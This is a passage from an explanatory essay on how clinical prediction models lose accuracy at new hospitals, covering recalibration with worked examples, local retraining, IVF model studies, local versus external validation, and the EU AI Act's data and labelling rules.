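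The two findings are compatible, because P(Y) can change through a difference in recording, such as hospital B's intensive care rule, or through a true shift in prevalence. Gardner and colleagues didn't try to separate these causes. In their tests, methods designed to handle a change in P(Y) didn't close the gap, which may mean that more than prevalence had changed.

They also chose tasks where accuracy was known to differ between settings, so we can't tell from their results how often models fail. The losses varied widely. Models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly lost 34 points in new schools, while models that predict income lost about 1 point in a new region of the United States. That 1-point loss is far smaller than the loss between California and Puerto Rico, although both studies used census data to predict income. The loss in one new place is therefore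 a poor guide to the loss in another, even for the same task.

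## What can be done about a mismatch, and who has to check?

Once hospital B has local labels and knows why the model makes more errors there, it can choose a repair. The easiest repairs change only how staff use the model's scores. Changing the model or the labels takes much more work.

| Remedy | When it fits | What it costs | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | The model ranks patients well but gives too many or too few flags | A local test | Poor ranking, or a label that records the wrong thing |
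| Recalibrate | The ranking is good, but the risks are too high, too low or too extreme | The true local rate, or a larger labelled sample for finer corrections | Poor ranking, or a label that records the wrong thing |
| Retrain on local data | The same readings lead to different outcomes locally | Many labelled local cases and a new test | Faults in the local labels |
| Relabel the data | Raters followed a different definition | Many hours of experts' time, then retraining | Missing inputs or missing kinds of patient |
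| Choose another label | The recorded quantity is a poor proxy | Access to a better record, then retraining | Anything that no record captures |
| Build a local model | Existing models lack important inputs or categories | All the data and labelling, plus staff to maintain the model | Too few local cases, or faults in the local labels |
| Do not deploy | No affordable repair makes the model better than current practice | Any benefit the model would have brought | Faults in current practice |

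### Recalibrating the risks

Suppose a model was developed at a hospital where 10% of patients were seriously ill, and its predicted risks there averaged 10%. At a new hospital, only 4% of patients are seriously ill. If this is a prevalence shift, only the starting odds of illness have changed.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of illness are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 at the old hospital and 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.042 at the new one, which is 0.375 times as high. The analyst therefore multiplies each patient's odds by 0.375. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%:

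- the original odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- the new odds are 0.429 × 0.375 = 0.161
- the new risk is 0.161 / 1.161, or about 14%.

Multiplying the risk itself by 0.4 would give 12%, which is close to the correct answer, but it would turn a risk of 90% into 36% instead of the correct 77%.

The 10% in this calculation has to be the old hospital's rate. The model's average prediction for the new hospital's patients will usually be below 10% already, because fewer of them have worrying readings. An analyst who used that average instead would correct too little.

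Recalibration doesn't change the AUROC. A hospital that only wants to flag patients could move the threshold instead, because the patients whose corrected risk is above 10% are the same ones whose original risk was above 23%.

The same correction does harm if the label records the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of the new hospital's patients are seriously ill too, but its database records 4% because it counts only those who get an intensive care bed. The model's 30% was right, and recalibration cuts it to 14%. If nurses act on scores of 20% or more, the patient is no longer flagged. A later test against the same database would show the recalibrated model to be well calibrated.

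Recalibration is safer when there is little room to define the outcome differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so it still ranked patients about as well as before.

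Predicted risks can also be too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Analysts can correct this with

logit(new risk) = α + β × logit(old risk)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The worked example above has β = 1 and α = log(0.375), or about −0.98. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. A correction of that size can be necessary. Van Calster and colleagues report that for one model of deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the average β was 0.50.

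*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. It describes updating a model by first adjusting the calibration intercept (α), then adjusting α and the calibration slope (β) together, and refitting the whole model if that isn't enough. In the UK, models built on national records came to underestimate birth rates in later patients, and recalibration restored their performance.

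### When recalibration is not enough

Recalibration can't change the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) mentions a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they received more intensive care. A model trained on such records would rate asthma patients as low-risk. That rating could be dangerous at a hospital that doesn't give them the extra care, and raising or lowering every patient's predicted risk wouldn't correct it. The hospital would have to retrain the model on its own patients.

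Retraining can start from the existing model, as it did in the Nepali endoscopy study. But a retrained model copies any faults in the local labels. If the label is the problem, the hospital has to either pay experts to relabel records or find a better quantity to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they combined health with cost.

Even a label like "live birth" can have several definitions. Some of the studies that Shahzad and colleagues reviewed counted only births after at least 22 weeks of pregnancy, and others only those after at least 28. More importantly, some models predict the chance of a birth from one embryo transfer, and others the chance from all the embryos that one round of treatment produces. A clinic can't turn the first kind of prediction into the second by recalibrating the model. Recalibration could make the average prediction match the average outcome, but a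 model trained only on women who reached a transfer has no data on those whose treatment stopped earlier.

Sometimes it is best not to use a model for a particular purpose. Futoma and colleagues imagine a doctor deciding whether to use a model to allocate ventilators when it was built to predict death in intensive care. Many of those deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, which depends partly on the patient's wishes, so the model partly predicts whose treatment will stop. Even if the model were trained on more records of the same kind, a hospital that rationed ventilators by its scores could deny them to people because they resembled earlier patients who had chosen to stop treatment.

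### Do local models do better?

The fertility review offers some evidence on whether a clinic should use an existing model or build its own. It covers 48 studies of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb.

One model performed almost as well at a new hospital as it did where it was developed. *Development and external validation of a three-stage model to predict live birth* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 8,389 treatment cycles from a centre in Shenzhen, China. The model makes one prediction at the first consultation, another after the drugs that stimulate the ovaries, and a third just before embryo transfer. On held-back patients, the three predictions had AUROCs of 0.678, 0.725 and 0.731. At a hospital in Wuhan, the third prediction had an AUROC of 0.719, only 0.012 lower.

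This was a fairly easy transfer because both hospitals were in China, the study applied one definition of live birth to both, and the birth rates were almost the same (43.4% among the held-back patients and 44.7% in Wuhan). The samples are also small, so the true change could be anything from a gain of about 0.02 to a loss of about 0.05. Another Chinese model's score in the review fell from 0.88 to 0.69 at a second hospital. Across the seven studies that tested a model both in its original setting and on a later period or another centre, the average loss was 0.041, but the uncertainty range included no loss.

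The best case for local models comes from six American fertility centres, where researchers compared centre-specific models with one built on a national registry. In tests on 4,635 patients, the two kinds of model had similar AUROCs. The centre-specific models had better Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1). They also had a larger area under the precision–recall curve (0.75 compared with 0.69), which summarises PPV at different levels of sensitivity. The registry model tended to predict lower chances of a birth, which could discourage patients from starting treatment or insurers from paying for it.

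Shahzad and colleagues see this as a reason to calibrate models locally more than to improve their ranking. The Brier score is consistent with that view, but the precision–recall curve depends only on how a model ranks patients, so recalibrating the registry model within a centre would not have improved the curve.

Other comparisons found smaller gains. At a Chinese centre with 26,382 cycles, established models had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69 and a local model had 0.71, though the local model's test included patients whose data was used to build it. At a Belgian centre, refitting an older British model to local records worked nearly as well as building a new, more complex one, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69 on later couples.

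*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of predictions in intensive care, found that simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. This is encouraging for hospitals without large computing budgets, but the models differed in both complexity and where they were trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

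These results are only moderately strong evidence for localising. Shahzad and colleagues judged 47 of the 48 IVF studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias, and there was no evidence that using any of the models changed decisions or led to more births.

### Should a model have to work everywhere?

Many medical journals want researchers to test a new model at another hospital, and companies like to sell one product to every customer. Futoma and colleagues think this emphasis on models that work everywhere is mistaken. In their invented example, a large referral hospital builds a model that helps staff prevent outbreaks of a contagious gut infection. A rural partner hospital adopts it and gets poor results, because the model had implicitly learned from a setting with an antibiotic-use policy, which the rural hospital lacks. They argue that the referral hospital should keep using the model,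 since its failure elsewhere doesn't make it less useful where it was built.

They also see a trade-off in making a model portable. Information about local practice often predicts outcomes well, so removing it may reduce accuracy at every site. They make an exception for research into the biology of a disease, where local habits shouldn't influence the answer. They would still test a model on later patients at its own hospital.

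In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test a model on its past records, run it silently on new patients, adjust it using the results, and repeat the test regularly. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a step towards local validation.

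*From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed. External validation shows how far the link between inputs and outcome holds when the patients, measurements or health system change. The paper also says that no tool is ever fully validated and that researchers must repeat their tests as practice changes.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend both a local study before a hospital starts using a model and tests at many sites to measure how much performance varies. Using results from 24 groups of patients, they report that the COVID-19 model mentioned above would probably have an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.87 in a new group, and that the number of deaths would probably be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. A hospital could learn from these ranges that the model might rank its patients reasonably well, but that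 it shouldn't trust the predicted risks without checking them.

It seems most sensible for a hospital to use results from many other sites to choose which products to try, and then to test those products locally. A hospital can't run a local trial of every product on sale, but the other sites' results give too wide a range to replace the local test.

Recurring local validation also has two weaknesses that Youssef and colleagues don't discuss. It scores the model against local labels, so at hospital B a model that copied the intensive care rule would score well. And once staff act on the model's predictions, preventing illness can make the model look inaccurate. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk, and treatment prompted by the flags prevents half of the expected illnesses, so 20 patients become ill instead of 40. An analyst who then recalibrated the model would halve the predicted risk,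 and future patients might not reach the threshold for the treatment that protected earlier patients. Van Calster and colleagues warn that using a model effectively can make its predictions inaccurate in this way.

### Can small hospitals afford to check?

Even the common rule of 100 cases with the outcome is hard for a small clinic to meet. If the clinic sees 1,000 patients a year and 4% have the outcome, collecting 100 cases would take two and a half years, and its patients and treatments could change in the meantime. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adjusting a model, but they don't estimate what repeated testing would cost a small hospital.

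A small clinic could start by measuring only its true rate of illness. With 1,000 labelled patients and a rate of 4%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.8% to 5.2%. In the worked example, the patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a corrected risk between 10% and 17%, which may be precise enough for some decisions. At ten minutes of doctors' time per record, the labelling would take about 170 hours. The rate alone wouldn't show whether the model ranked patients well or failed for a particular group.

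Hospitals can also share some of the work. Futoma and colleagues suggest that a model might transfer to a neighbouring hospital with very similar practices, and that one hospital's methods for preparing data and monitoring a model can help another even when the model doesn't transfer. Shahzad and colleagues add that small models are easier to retrain and audit where resources are limited. But someone still has to collect the local data. Of the 48 IVF studies, 26 came from China, six from the UK and none from Africa, so an African clinic has little evidence for deciding which model to try first.

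### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for ordinary products cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone software for sensitive uses, such as hiring. In the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, Article 10(4) requires datasets to account for what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the developer intends people to use the system. The duty applies "to the extent required by the intended purpose".

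This is close to a legal rule against the portability trap, and it covers both training and test data. It doesn't require the data to come from the target setting, or each hospital to test the system before using it.

The law also covers labels. Article 10(2) requires suitable practices for "annotation, labelling" and for forming assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used intensive care admission as a label would therefore have to consider whether it represents serious illness. Recital 67, an introductory passage of the Act, states more explicitly (in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that datasets, "including the labels", should be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. But the Act doesn't explain how a developer should show that a label means the same thing in every place where customers will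 use the system.

Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflect the intended setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) (European Commission, *Article 42*). This encourages developers to use local data, which helps with covariate shift but less with bad labels. For example, a model trained and tested on hospital B's own database could qualify despite the intensive care rule. However, the presumption doesn't extend to Article 10(2), so the developer would still have to examine the labels and the assumptions behind them.

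None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the start date for most high-risk rules but didn't change the wording of Articles 10(4) and 42(1). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and is now 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

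One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards detailing how developers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Other rules already apply to medical AI. Shahzad and colleagues cite requirements in the EU, the United States and China, and say that all three cover data governance, human oversight and monitoring after a product goes on sale. That list of topics alone doesn't establish whether a hospital must test a model on labelled data from its own patients before using it.

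The law can also put the duty on the institution that uses a tool, as it did with the Canadian prison service in Ewert's case. Article 10 covers how companies develop a system, so its requirements fall mainly on the developer. That makes sense for the training data, which hospital B may never see. But the developer may not know how hospital B decides who gets an intensive care bed, and it can't check any assumption about this unless the hospital tells it.
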